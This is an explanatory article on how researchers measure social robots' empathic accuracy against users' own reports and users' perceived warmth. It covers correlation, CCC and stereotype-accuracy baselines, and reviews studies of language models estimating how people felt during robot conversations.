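# Measuring empathic accuracy and perceived warmth in social robots

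## Two different questions about a robot's empathy

A social robot has a physical body and is built to interact with people through speech, expression, gesture or touch. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) traces the effort to give such machines some form of empathy back to the early 1990s, with uses ranging from health counselling to tutoring. Researchers judge the result by checking whether the robot is right about what a person feels, or by asking the person whether the robot seemed to care. Both results tend to be called empathy, although a robot can do well on one and badly on the other.

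Suppose a woman feels ashamed and tells her home robot that her manager corrected her figures in front of the whole team. One robot tilts its head, lowers its voice and tells her that she must be exhausted and deserves a rest, which is kind but misreads her. Another correctly tells her, in a flat voice, that she is ashamed because her colleagues were watching. The everyday meaning of "empathic" doesn't clearly settle which robot was empathic, so it is better to split the word into qualities that someone could measure.

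*Empathic accuracy* is how closely an observer's inference about a person's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report. To measure it, a researcher would ask the woman to write down privately what she felt, then compare her account with the robot's guess from its log. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* explains that the psychologist William Ickes, who developed the best-known method for measuring empathic accuracy in people, treats it purely as the skill of correctly working out the specific things someone else is thinking and feeling. This definition doesn't require goodwill, so a poker player who reads an opponent well in order to win their money has high empathic accuracy. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* uses this example to explain why some researchers want to drop the word "empathic".

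*Perceived warmth* is a user's impression that the robot is friendly and means well. *Perceived empathy* is a user's impression that the robot understands and responds to their feelings, whether or not it does. Users may all find a cheerful robot that only ever says good morning warm without thinking that it understands them. An *outcome* is a result that matters apart from the user's opinion of the robot, such as whether the woman in the kitchen sleeps that night or talks to her manager the next day.

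Something like the kitchen scene has happened in a laboratory. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), four lab members each chatted for about eight minutes with a Nao, a small humanoid robot whose speech came from a language model (an AI system that predicts text). On average, they rated the robot's warmth 6.71 out of 9, their own enjoyment 4.5 out of 5, and the strangeness of the conversation 3.5 out of 5. The robot's average estimates were 4.5 for enjoyment and 1.25 for strangeness. With four people this is only an illustration, but they had a pleasant time with a robot that largely missed how odd some of them found the conversation.

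Whether a robot could really feel sorry is a separate question, and none of the four quantities above depends on the answer. Lim and Yalçin take the question seriously, and it bears on whether a sympathetic robot deceives people. The four quantities also don't cover the empathy that people feel *for* robots. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review that the psychologist Daryl Cameron, the engineer Alan Wagner and colleagues published in December 2025, is a good introduction to empathy in both directions.

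### Three viewpoints on one exchange

Psychotherapy researchers faced the same ambiguity decades earlier with human listeners. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides an empathic exchange into three phases. First, the listener takes in what the speaker is going through and resonates with it. Then the listener expresses that understanding, in words or otherwise. Finally, the speaker becomes aware of being understood. The listener is best placed to report on the first phase, an outside observer on the second, and the speaker on the third.

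The scheme is useful because it accounts for the gaps between phases. Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, describes therapists who are closely in tune with a client but hesitate to interrupt, are unsure how to express their understanding, or run out of time. Even when they do convey it, the message may reach the client with something added or missing. He therefore expected measures from different phases to agree only loosely, and they do.

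*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) sorts the measures used in therapy research by viewpoint. Empathic accuracy needs a fourth category because it compares two people's accounts. Measures of a robot's empathy can be sorted the same way.

| What the measure captures | In psychotherapy | With a social robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the helper grasps | The therapist rates their own understanding | The robot's log holds its inference about the user |
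| What an observer sees expressed | Trained raters score short stretches of tape | Raters score video of the robot's words, face and movement |
| What the recipient receives | The client fills in a questionnaire | The user rates how far the robot understood and cared |
| How well helper and recipient match | A researcher compares the therapist's prediction of the client's answers with the answers | A researcher compares the robot's inference with the user's own report |

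The fit is imperfect in one place, because Barrett-Lennard treats the helper's grasp as a felt response. For him, a listener who merely mirrors back a speaker's words "with manner of concern" has not expressed empathy. Much of what social robots do would fail by that standard. An evaluator can leave open whether the robot feels anything, since a log entry that reads "ashamed" is right or wrong either way.

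The flat-voiced robot identified the woman's state correctly, but its delivery removed most of the value of that accuracy. The kind-voiced robot misread her state, yet outside raters might still score it well because they do not know what she privately felt, and she might score it well too. Only the comparison in the last row of the table is sure to reveal the error.

Some writing on robots treats these two questions as one. *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction* (2022), a systematic review, defines a robot's empathy as the capability to recognise a person's emotional state, thoughts and situation and to produce responses that elicit a positive perception. This definition combines recognition with a well-received response, so it is unclear how to classify a robot that achieves only one. The review's process model is more precise because it separates what the robot concludes internally from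 what it shows.

### Warmth as a judgement of intent

Perceived warmth comes from a different tradition, the study of how people judge each other. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that people meeting a stranger need to determine first whether the stranger intends them good or harm, and then whether the stranger can act on that intent. Warmth is the judgement of intent, which covers friendliness, sincerity and helpfulness, and competence is the judgement of ability, which covers intelligence and skill. In one line of research that they review, warmth and competence together accounted for 82% of the variation in how people perceived everyday social behaviour.

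*A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002) sets out the stereotype content model, which applies the dimensions of warmth and competence to social groups. The model's main claim is that stereotypes are often mixed. People see some groups as warm but incompetent and pity them, and see others as competent but cold and envy them. They tend to see groups that compete with them as cold and high-status groups as competent.

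The kind-voiced robot and the flat-voiced robot fall in the two mixed corners of the model, though pity and envy may be too strong for a kitchen robot. There is reason to think the model's dimensions carry over to robots. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* cites evidence that people judge AI agents on warmth and competence much as they judge humans. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people rated a robot with words from Fiske's scale, such as "well-intentioned" and "sincere".

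If they do carry over, some habits of human judgement could mislead an evaluator. According to Fiske and colleagues, people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight. They can still see someone as competent after a few blunders, as with the absent-minded professor, but can quickly stop seeing someone as warm after a lapse into unkindness. So one misreading may do little harm to the kind-voiced robot's reputation, and the flat-voiced robot may not seem much warmer for being right.

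The halo effect can also distort users' ratings of a robot. When people judge an individual rather than a group, their ratings of warmth and competence tend to rise together modestly, because they expect an individual to be good or bad overall. A pleasant voice could therefore raise a user's rating of how well the robot understood them without improving its understanding.

### What a body adds

A text chatbot can only read and write words. A social robot may also use its face, voice, gaze, distance from a person and touch sensors, and most of these help it both read people and communicate with them. For example, a robot that turns its head towards a speaker gets a better camera image of her face and also looks attentive. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019), a review of 65 studies, describes a robot's body as the structure, sensors and motors through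 which it interacts with the world. The review notes that parts gain new functions when a robot is used socially, such as a gripper with separately moving fingers that can also serve as a hand for gesturing.

*Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality counsellor, similar to a social robot but without a physical body, whose expressions closely follow the user's. A headset tracked the muscles around the user's mouth and brows. When the signal for a smile stayed above a threshold for 30 video frames, the counsellor smiled, and when the user lowered their brows for as long, the counsellor lowered its own. If the user's head tilted more than 10 degrees, the counsellor's head followed a second later. The system does not infer what the person feels, so someone who frowns in concentration gets a frown back. The mimicry makes the counsellor responsive,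 and possibly likeable, but does not make it accurate about the user's feelings. In the trial, which had 20 participants, the counsellor's wording increased perceived empathy more reliably than its mimicry did.

Words also seem to matter more than visual cues for accuracy, at least when the observer is human. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews experiments in which people inferred a stranger's thoughts from a recording. Those who heard the words without the picture did about as well as those who had both. Those who had the picture but could not make out the words did worse, in one experiment even worse than people who had only a transcript. A robot's camera may still be useful, since software may find signals that people miss, but more sensors do not necessarily make a robot more accurate.

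The case that a body changes *impressions* is stronger, though it has limits. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the same room as the user than on a screen. People responded alike to a robot and a virtual character when both appeared on a screen, which suggests that the benefit comes from sharing the room. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that a physical body amplifies the social effect of the same behaviour, for good or harm, but also reports work with children in which a body made no difference to most ratings. Results for touch are also mixed. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026), people who touched a humanoid robot felt closer to it afterwards, but their ratings of its communality, a trait close to warmth, did not change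 significantly.

A robot may also make the right inference but express sympathy too late to seem attentive. The virtual counsellor began its reply about a second and a half after receiving the user's final words, and its mimicry lagged by two to four seconds. Lim and Yalçin count processing delays among the main obstacles to empathic robots.

### Correlation and effect size

Almost all the evidence on accuracy, warmth and outcomes is reported as one of two kinds of number. A *correlation*, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together in an exact straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises.

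Before their pilot with the Nao, Lockwood and colleagues gave five language models the transcripts of 25 older adults' conversations with another robot. The models estimated how each person had felt, which the adults had already rated themselves. For enjoyment, the best model's estimates correlated with the adults' ratings at 0.72. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measurements have in common, which here is about half. For a correlation of 0.31, which Elliott and colleagues call a medium effect, the share is less than 10%. For comfort, the correlations ran from −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to give the highest estimates to the people who had found the conversation strangest. With only 25 people, all these correlations are imprecise, and an observed 0.72 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.87.

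A correlation is unaffected by constant error. One of the models estimated people's interest at 4.36 out of 5 on average, while their own ratings averaged 3.20. A model that overestimated everyone's interest by the same amount would still have a correlation of 1, because its estimates would rise and fall with people's own ratings. *Tracking accuracy* is how closely the estimates rise and fall with those ratings, and *directional bias* is the average overestimate or underestimate. A correlation also doesn't establish cause. If users who rate a robot as caring also recover faster, the caring may have helped, or people who are recovering may give more generous ratings.

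A *standardised effect size* describes how far apart two groups or conditions are. The most common version, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores around their average. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

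For example, participants in *Calm beats cute*, a study of designs for a breathing companion robot, rated the warmth of an animal-like version at 4.12 on average and of a machine-like version at 2.35. The reported *d* of 1.46 is very large, and it came from a change in appearance, with no change in how well the robot read people. Dividing the 1.77-point gap by the spread of each set of ratings, roughly 0.9, would give a *d* of nearly 2. Dividing instead by the spread of each person's own *difference* between the two designs, a common choice when the same people rate both, gives the lower reported value. Two studies can therefore report different effect sizes for the same gap, so readers should check which divisor each one used.

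Researchers can use these tools to ask two precise questions. The first is whether empathic accuracy or the user's impression of the robot correlates better with outcomes across users. Barrett-Lennard's theory favours the impression, on the grounds that help has to be received before it can work. The second is how many standard deviations warmth, perceived empathy and accuracy each move when a developer repeatedly adjusts a robot to earn higher user ratings. If the measure that rises is not the one that predicts outcomes, the robot's ratings can improve without any benefit to its users.

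## Measuring whether the robot's inference is right

Both questions require an accuracy score for each user, which takes five steps to produce. The evaluator chooses a state for the robot to infer, collects the user's own report of it, records the robot's inference before the robot can access that report, scores the match, and subtracts the score expected from guessing. The last step is easy to skip, but without it a robot that ignores its user can appear accurate.

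Whether a robot's inference counts as right depends on which state the evaluator chooses to measure. The woman in the kitchen could report that she felt ashamed, that the last minute was unpleasant, or that she enjoyed the conversation overall, and a robot could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. It makes sense to choose the state that the robot acts on. If a robot lowers its voice whenever it detects distress, the evaluator should test whether it detects distress at the right moments, which a single rating at the end of the visit won't show.

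The evaluator also needs a record of the robot's inference. A robot with an emotion classifier logs a label, but one that runs on a language model may produce a sympathetic reply without recording any estimate of what the user feels. The evaluator then has to prompt the model for an estimate at each turn, and should keep that estimate from the user. If the robot tells a user that she sounds ashamed, she may use the same word in her own report, which would make the robot's inference look more accurate than it was. In the pilot with the Nao, Lockwood and colleagues had the language model return a set of ratings with each reply while the participant rated the same items, and neither had access to the other's ratings.

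### Getting the person's own report

*Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes Ickes's method, video-cued recall, in detail. A researcher films someone in conversation. That person then watches the recording and pauses it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, or the researcher pauses it at fixed intervals. At each pause, the person writes down what they had been thinking or feeling. Observers watch the same recording with the same pauses and write down their guesses. Independent judges then compare each guess with the person's own entry.

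The scoring in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* is typical. A judge gives 0 if the guess has different content from the entry, 1 if the content is similar, and 2 if it is essentially the same. If the woman wrote "ashamed, because everyone heard", a robot that logged "embarrassed in front of her colleagues" would probably earn 2, "upset about work" might earn 1, and "tired" would earn 0. The final score is the percentage of possible points, so a 2, a 1 and a 0 at three stops give 50%. That would be a very good result, since the men in that study averaged about 20% when inferring their partners' thoughts.

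The method has two versions. In one, observers watch recordings of strangers and infer their thoughts. In the other, they infer the thoughts of someone they have just talked to. Therapy researchers use both to study how well therapists read clients. With the first version, an evaluator can collect recordings and reports once and use them to test every new robot model or software update, but a robot watching a recording can't ask a question when it is unsure. The live version tests the robot as people will meet it, but doesn't allow a fair comparison between robots, because each one helps shape the conversation it has to interpret.

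Video-cued recall takes a lot of work. Users have to watch their own conversation again, and in the couples study four trained judges rated each part of the data. Users may also leave out thoughts that embarrass them, or invent a thought for a moment when they had none. Some places legally restrict recording emotion.

Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008), in *It Takes Two*, used a quicker method called continuous rating. They filmed 14 people talking about the most positive and most negative events in their lives that they were comfortable describing. The speakers then watched their own videos and rated how they had felt from moment to moment, using a slider on a 9-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Another 33 people each watched 20 clips and used the same slider to rate how they thought the speaker felt. The researchers averaged each set of ratings over 5-second intervals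 and correlated the two series. The average correlation was 0.47, and individual scores ranged from −0.82 to 0.99.

This method needs no judges, and a robot can easily log an estimate every few seconds. But a person's feeling at one moment resembles their feeling five seconds earlier, so two slowly changing series can correlate by accident. Zaki and colleagues dealt with this by removing from each series the part that the previous value predicted. Correlation also requires ratings that vary, so they could not use speakers whose own ratings barely changed. For the same reason, it would be impossible to score a robot's accuracy with someone who feels roughly the same throughout a quiet evening with it. *Not As Good as You Think?* averaged over two-second stretches, which would lower the score of a robot whose estimates arrive late more than five-second stretches would.

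The method's main limitation is that it measures only how good or bad someone feels. A robot could track the woman's mood perfectly without recognizing that her feelings were about her manager. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both methods on the same observers, and it found no correlation between the two scores. A good slider score therefore doesn't show that a robot would do well on video-cued recall.

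Accuracy also depends on the person being read. In the study by Zaki and colleagues, observers were more accurate about speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive (a correlation of 0.21), while the observers' own self-rated empathy was almost unrelated to their accuracy (0.04). If one robot is tested on expressive users and another on reserved ones, the first may score higher for reasons unrelated to its software. Two robots should be tested on the same people, or at least on large groups assigned at random.

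### Scoring the match

Suppose a user rates how pleasant her feelings are at six moments, on a scale from 1 to 9, and two robots each estimate her ratings.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's report | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot A's estimate | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot B's estimate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The obvious score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the mistakes regardless of direction. Robot A is off by 2 points every time, so its error is 2. Robot B is off by 2, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so its error is 1. Robot B scores better even though it doesn't read the user at all. It always guesses the middle of her range, which anyone could do after seeing her average.

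The correlation reveals the difference. Its formula is:

*r* = covariance of reports and estimates ÷ (standard deviation of reports × standard deviation of estimates)

The covariance is the average product of each report's difference from the average report and the matching estimate's difference from the average estimate. Robot A's estimates rise and fall exactly with the user's reports, so its correlation is 1. Robot B's estimates have a standard deviation of zero, so calculating its correlation would mean dividing by zero, and the result is undefined. Statistical software usually returns a blank here. An evaluator who then averages the remaining users leaves out the robot's worst performances, so it is better to count a constant estimate as zero tracking.

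Directional bias is simpler:

bias = average estimate − average report

The bias is +2 for Robot A and 0 for Robot B. A bias of zero means only that the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the robot's inferences can still be poor, as with Robot B.

Engineers who work on emotion recognition often use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, which combines tracking and bias in one number:

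CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of reports + variance of estimates + bias²)

The CCC reaches 1 only if every estimate equals the report, and it falls if the estimates are scattered, shifted up or down, or squeezed into too narrow a range. For Robot A, the covariance and both variances (the squared standard deviations) are 1.67, so the CCC is 3.33 ÷ 7.33, or 0.45. For Robot B, the covariance is 0, and so is the CCC. This ranks the robots sensibly but doesn't show why Robot A scored so low. A robot that tracks the reports badly but has no bias could also score 0.45, and it would be much harder to repair than Robot A, which an engineer can fix by subtracting 2 from each estimate.

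The psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny proposed a model in 2011, the *truth and bias model*, that keeps the two apart. It is a regression, meaning that it finds the weights which best predict the estimates from other quantities:

estimate − average report = *b₀* + *t* × (report − average report) + *b* × (bias variable − its average) + error

Here *b₀* is the directional bias. The weight *t*, which they call the truth force, is how many points the robot's estimate moves when the user's report moves by one point. If we leave out the bias variable for now, Robot A has a *b₀* of 2 and a *t* of 1, and Robot B has 0 for both. Unlike a correlation, the truth force also reflects how far the estimates move. If a robot's estimates moved by only half a point for every point in the user's reports, *t* would be 0.5, but the correlation could still be 1. Such a robot would detect the direction of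 every change but underestimate its size.

The bias variable can be anything that might pull the estimates away from the truth. In studies of couples, it is often the observer's own feelings, since people tend to assume that their partner feels as they do. For a robot, a useful choice is the average report of all the other users at the same moment. If *b* is large and *t* is close to zero, the estimates follow the typical user and hardly respond to the individual. Six moments from a single person are too few to fit the model, so the analyst pools data from many users and lets the weights vary between them.

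The same kind of regression can compare two settings. *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions* tested whether people's ratings of their own pain predicted observers' ratings of it, and whether the prediction was stronger over a live link than with a recording. An evaluator could use this design to check whether a robot's accuracy on recordings carries over to live users.

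### Subtracting what guessing would achieve

Robot A's perfect correlation is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the six moments belong to a fixed script in which the robot asks about a recent problem, tells a joke and says goodbye. A second user goes through the same script and reports 3, 3, 5, 5, 4, 4. Robot A's estimates for the first user correlate at 0.95 with the second user's reports. Nearly everyone's mood follows the script, so a robot could score very well by memorising how mood usually changes during it.

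*Stereotype accuracy* is the accuracy an observer gains by guessing what a typical person would feel, without reading the individual. In the 1950s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach warned in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* that the accuracy scores of the day mixed several things together. For example, a robot might predict how 30 users will rate a conversation for enjoyment, interest and strangeness. It might be right about the general level of the ratings (*elevation*), about which users give high ratings to everything (*differential elevation*), or about most people giving higher ratings for enjoyment than for interest (*stereotype accuracy* in the narrow sense). It might also show *differential accuracy*, such as by noticing that a particular user enjoyed the conversation but found it unusually strange. Most people would call only differential accuracy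 reading someone's feelings.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of methodological criticism seriously held back research on empathic accuracy until a revival that Ickes's work exemplifies. Language models make the problem urgent again because they are trained on an enormous amount of text about how people usually react.

In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 550 short video clips and had it estimate how strongly viewers would feel each of 80 emotions. Its estimates correlated with viewers' own ratings at 0.37 for the average clip. The ratings of two groups of viewers correlated with each other at only 0.31, partly because each group's average rested on just two people per emotion. Although the study addressed a different question, it shows that Gemini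 did about as well as a small sample of other viewers, with no information about the individuals whose emotions it was estimating.

The match can be much closer when researchers average over many people. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. For happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, its ratings of words correlated with the human averages at around 0.9. Repeated runs of the model also varied less than people do. Averaging removes the individual differences that a robot would have to detect, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well the model would do with one person.

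Stereotype accuracy has some value. A robot that assumes a bereaved man is sad will usually be right, and may be more useful than one that infers nothing about his feelings. But it will be wrong about a man who is mostly relieved, and he may most need someone to notice how he feels.

To separate the two, an evaluator can pair the robot's inferences with the wrong users:

1. Score each user's inferences against that user's own reports, and average the scores.
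2. Pair each user's inferences with the reports of someone else who was at the same point in the same kind of session, and score those pairs in the same way. Repeat this with many random pairings.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

In the example, Robot A's gain in correlation for the first user is 1 minus 0.95, or 0.05. Robot B makes the same estimates for everyone, so shuffling its users changes nothing, and its gain is zero on any score that counts a constant estimate as no tracking. Robot A's gain for the first user also falls to zero if the score is mean absolute error. Pairing its estimates for her with the second user's reports gives an error of 2, just as the correct pairing does, because the constant overestimate hides the small differences between the two women. On this score, a biased robot may seem to have learnt nothing about individuals until the evaluator removes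 the bias.

The estimate and the report in each pair have to come from comparable moments. If the evaluator matches an estimate from a tense moment with a report from a cheerful one, the baseline will be too low, and the robot will get credit for accuracy that comes from knowing the script. The same check works for video-cued recall if some of the guesses given to the judges are paired with another user's entries and mixed in unmarked with the rest.

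### Why labels from onlookers are not enough

Many emotion classifiers have reported accuracies far above any in this section so far, usually because their developers counted something other than the person's own report as correct. Collecting people's own reports is slow, so emotion recognition datasets mostly use labels from onlookers who watched or listened to a recording. A classifier that agrees with these labels has learnt what a person *seems* to feel. Other datasets contain faces that people posed on request, so a classifier that recognises fear in them has learnt what people do when asked to look afraid.

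In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a long review of the research, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argue against relying on faces to infer emotion. They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when concentrating or confused. A robot that detects anger by looking for scowls will therefore miss many angry people and label some people angry who are only concentrating or confused.

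Even professional actors don't pose emotions in a uniform way. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion, and found moderately consistent facial movements only for fear, happiness and surprise. Faces do carry some information about what people feel, though. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. But a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos may be far too weak for a robot to infer what one person feels at a given moment.

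In *The Role of Coherent Robot Behavior and Embodiment in Emotion Perception* (Fiorini, 2024), Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, showed people 60 pictures that psychologists had selected as positive, negative or neutral. A camera recorded their faces, and the best classifier sorted their emotions into the three classes with an accuracy of 0.97 when Pepper's gestures suited the pictures. The participants also rated their own feelings after every picture, so "correct" could mean that the classifier's output matched either the picture's standard category or the participant's own rating. Only a match with the participant's rating would show that the classifier had detected what the person felt. The accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because 21 of the 60 pictures were positive and a classifier that always output "positive" would match the picture's category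 35% of the time.

The most direct test is to score one system against both kinds of label. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) trained models on onlookers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on MuSE, a collection of 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. The ratings covered *valence* (how negative or positive) and *activation* (how calm or excited). An audio model's predictions of activation agreed with onlookers' ratings to some extent (a CCC of 0.48), but hardly at all with the speakers' own (0.03).

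The onlookers did no better on activation. Their ratings of MuSE showed no agreement with the speakers' own on activation (CCC −0.04), and the CCC for valence was 0.30. Agreement was much higher in IEMOCAP, a second collection in which actors performed conversations and rated their own feelings after watching the recordings, with CCCs of 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-reports probably explains the difference. If so, this is a problem for both video-cued recall and continuous rating, because a person who watches herself on video becomes partly an onlooker and may report how she looked rather than how she felt. The actors' exaggerated expressions could also explain the gap, and the two collections differ in too many ways to settle it. A cautious evaluator would also collect a quick rating during or right after the conversation,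 before the user sees any recording.

### What five language models made of 25 conversations

In their June 2026 paper, Lockwood and colleagues gave five language models conversations from an existing dataset. In these conversations, 25 Swedish-speaking older adults, with an average age of about 75, each talked for around seven minutes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. They then rated their satisfaction, enjoyment and interest, and how strange it felt to talk to the robot. The researchers reversed the strangeness ratings to make a comfort score.

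The models received English translations of the transcripts and instructions to take the robot's role. They answered the same questionnaire, reworded from the robot's point of view, so that "I enjoyed talking with the robot" became "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". Each model rated every conversation five times, giving 625 evaluations for this part of the study.

| Rating | Correlation with the adults' own ratings, lowest to highest model |
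|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Comfort | −0.67 to −0.44 |

The models' ratings were very consistent from one run to the next, even for comfort, which they overestimated by an average of 0.92 points on a 5-point scale. About 95% of the individual errors should fall between 2.4 points too low and 4.2 too high, a range that covers almost every error possible on that scale. The models' ratings also varied less than the adults' did, as expected when truth force is low.

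Lockwood and colleagues attribute the contrast to what people say aloud. People who enjoy a conversation tend to show it in their word choice and the length of their answers. Most of the adults who found the robot strange never mentioned it, and those who did sounded curious. The models seem to have counted that curiosity as positive. Seven people reported both high enjoyment and high strangeness, and the models rated all seven as comfortable.

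The researchers also ran VADER, a simple program that adds up the positive and negative associations of words. Its scores correlated with enjoyment at 0.67 and with satisfaction at 0.56. With only 25 people, there is no real difference between 0.67 and the best language model's 0.72, so most of the models' success on enjoyment comes from noticing cheerful words. The models may have had an advantage on interest, where VADER's correlation was 0.33.

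The negative correlation for comfort could also come from a scoring error. If the analysis reversed the strangeness ratings on only one side of the comparison, models that judged strangeness correctly would have produced a negative correlation. The researchers' check on 96 conversations written by GPT-4o, ranging from happy to hostile, leaves this possibility open. The strangeness item had a rank correlation of −1 with how positive the conversations were. A sensible judge would rate a hostile conversation as stranger than a happy one, so −1 is the right result for an item about strangeness and wrong only for an item about comfort, though Lockwood and colleagues interpret it as the same failure. The average overestimate of 0.92 doesn't depend on whether the ratings were reversed, because the adults' mean was 3.00, the midpoint of the scale, and reversing a scale doesn't move its midpoint.

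The pilot with the Nao gives some independent evidence of a real failure, because both the robot and the participants rated strangeness directly. Two of the four lab members talked to the robot about consciousness and souls, and both ended by rating the strangeness at 5 out of 5. One of them had raised the rating from 2 to 5 over four turns while the robot's estimate stayed at 2, and in the final questionnaire the robot rated the strangeness at 1. A third participant talked about fears and a difficult day, and the robot's ratings nearly matched the participant's.

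The fourth participant eventually told the robot that they didn't want to talk to it any more. At that turn, the robot's estimate of enjoyment dropped from 4 to 2 and its estimate of strangeness rose from 1 to 3, so it could evidently respond to open rejection. The pilot also shows that matching averages can hide individual errors. The robot's average for enjoyment matched the participants' own, but the reported spreads imply that it gave one person a 3 when nobody had rated their own enjoyment below 4.

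Neither study is strong evidence on its own. The first uses one dataset, one language and one robot, and its main finding depends on a single questionnaire item. Google Translate may also have removed hints of unease from the Swedish. The second involved four people who worked in the laboratory and were used to robots. The models are another limitation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already old when the researchers ran them between December 2025 and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger models in the study did better on enjoyment, satisfaction and interest, so a current model might well improve on 0.72. On comfort, the three OpenAI models did not differ significantly, so there is less reason to expect improvement there.

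Adding other kinds of input to the text didn't help in this study, but the test was hardly fair. The added inputs were emotion labels that another model had inferred from the text and computer-generated faces made to match those labels, so neither contained new information about the person.

### How newer models score

Language models do very well on emotional-intelligence tests that have an answer key. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave several models a test that describes situations and asks which emotion the person in them would most likely feel. GPT-4o scored 80%, and a group of psychology students scored 71%. GPT-4o and two other models also got full marks on stories about white lies, misunderstandings and double bluffs, although the best human group in that comparison was British eight-year-olds. On photographs of faces, GPT-4o averaged 83%, Claude 3.5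 Sonnet 40% and humans 67%.

These tests use invented people or posed expressions, so nobody can report a private feeling that contradicts the answer key. The right answer is the emotion that a situation normally produces. A high score is good evidence that a robot has the general knowledge about emotions it needs, which is close to what stereotype accuracy requires. The score does not measure whether the robot can tell when a particular user departs from the norm.

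Scores against people's own accounts of their emotions are much lower. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed. Human raters and five language models then tried to identify those emotions from screenshots. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the emotions a rater named that the writer had marked) and *recall* (the share of the writer's marked emotions that the rater named). The models averaged 0.40. Human raters who matched the writer in age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28.

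The models beat the humans mainly by finding more of the emotions that the post authors had marked. The models' recall was 0.50, against 0.29 for the matched raters. Both had a precision of 0.38, so more than half of the emotions they named were ones the author had not chosen. The test was also somewhat easier than inferring what the authors felt, because they marked what their posts expressed, and people often post something more cheerful than they feel.

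The results from El-Tawil and colleagues, published in January 2026, come closer to a robot's situation because the speakers rated how they felt. OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-20B read transcripts of the MuSE monologues with no special training. Its CCC was 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation. Models that the researchers had trained for emotion recognition did about the same, with a best of 0.34 for valence and 0.13 for activation.

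The valence score varied widely around its average, depending on the topic. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B rate how personally significant each monologue was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. Its CCC for valence rose to 0.8 for the most significant monologues and was close to zero for the least significant. When people talk about something that matters to them, their words apparently reveal whether they feel good or bad. However, the same model rated the significance and predicted the feelings, so it may have labelled a monologue as significant partly because its emotion was easy to read. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, for obvious errors. Even so, an evaluator should expect a robot to look far more accurate in a conversation about a bereavement than in one about the weather, and should test it on the kind of conversation it will have.

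These scores are weak evidence about the most capable multimodal models, which can take in a person's face, voice and words together. El-Tawil and colleagues tested audio and text separately, and both of their language models were small. Li and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on screenshots. The Nao's language model received camera images and a transcript of the user's words, but not the tone of voice, and for only three people. An evaluator choosing a model for a robot today will probably have to run the test on that model, which takes only days with a saved library of recordings and the speakers' own reports.

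## Measuring whether people feel the robot cares

A library of recordings can test a robot's accuracy, but whether people feel cared for depends on how the robot treats them, and only they can report it. Researchers usually ask them with a questionnaire straight after the conversation, and there are dozens to choose from. George Mason University's HRI (human-robot interaction) Scale Database rates questionnaires by the share of 13 checks they pass, such as whether the developers reported a test of reliability. The System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about ease of use, gets only 23%. Because the ratings measure how carefully the developers worked and reported, they don't show how well a questionnaire will do in a new study.

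### Questionnaires about warmth

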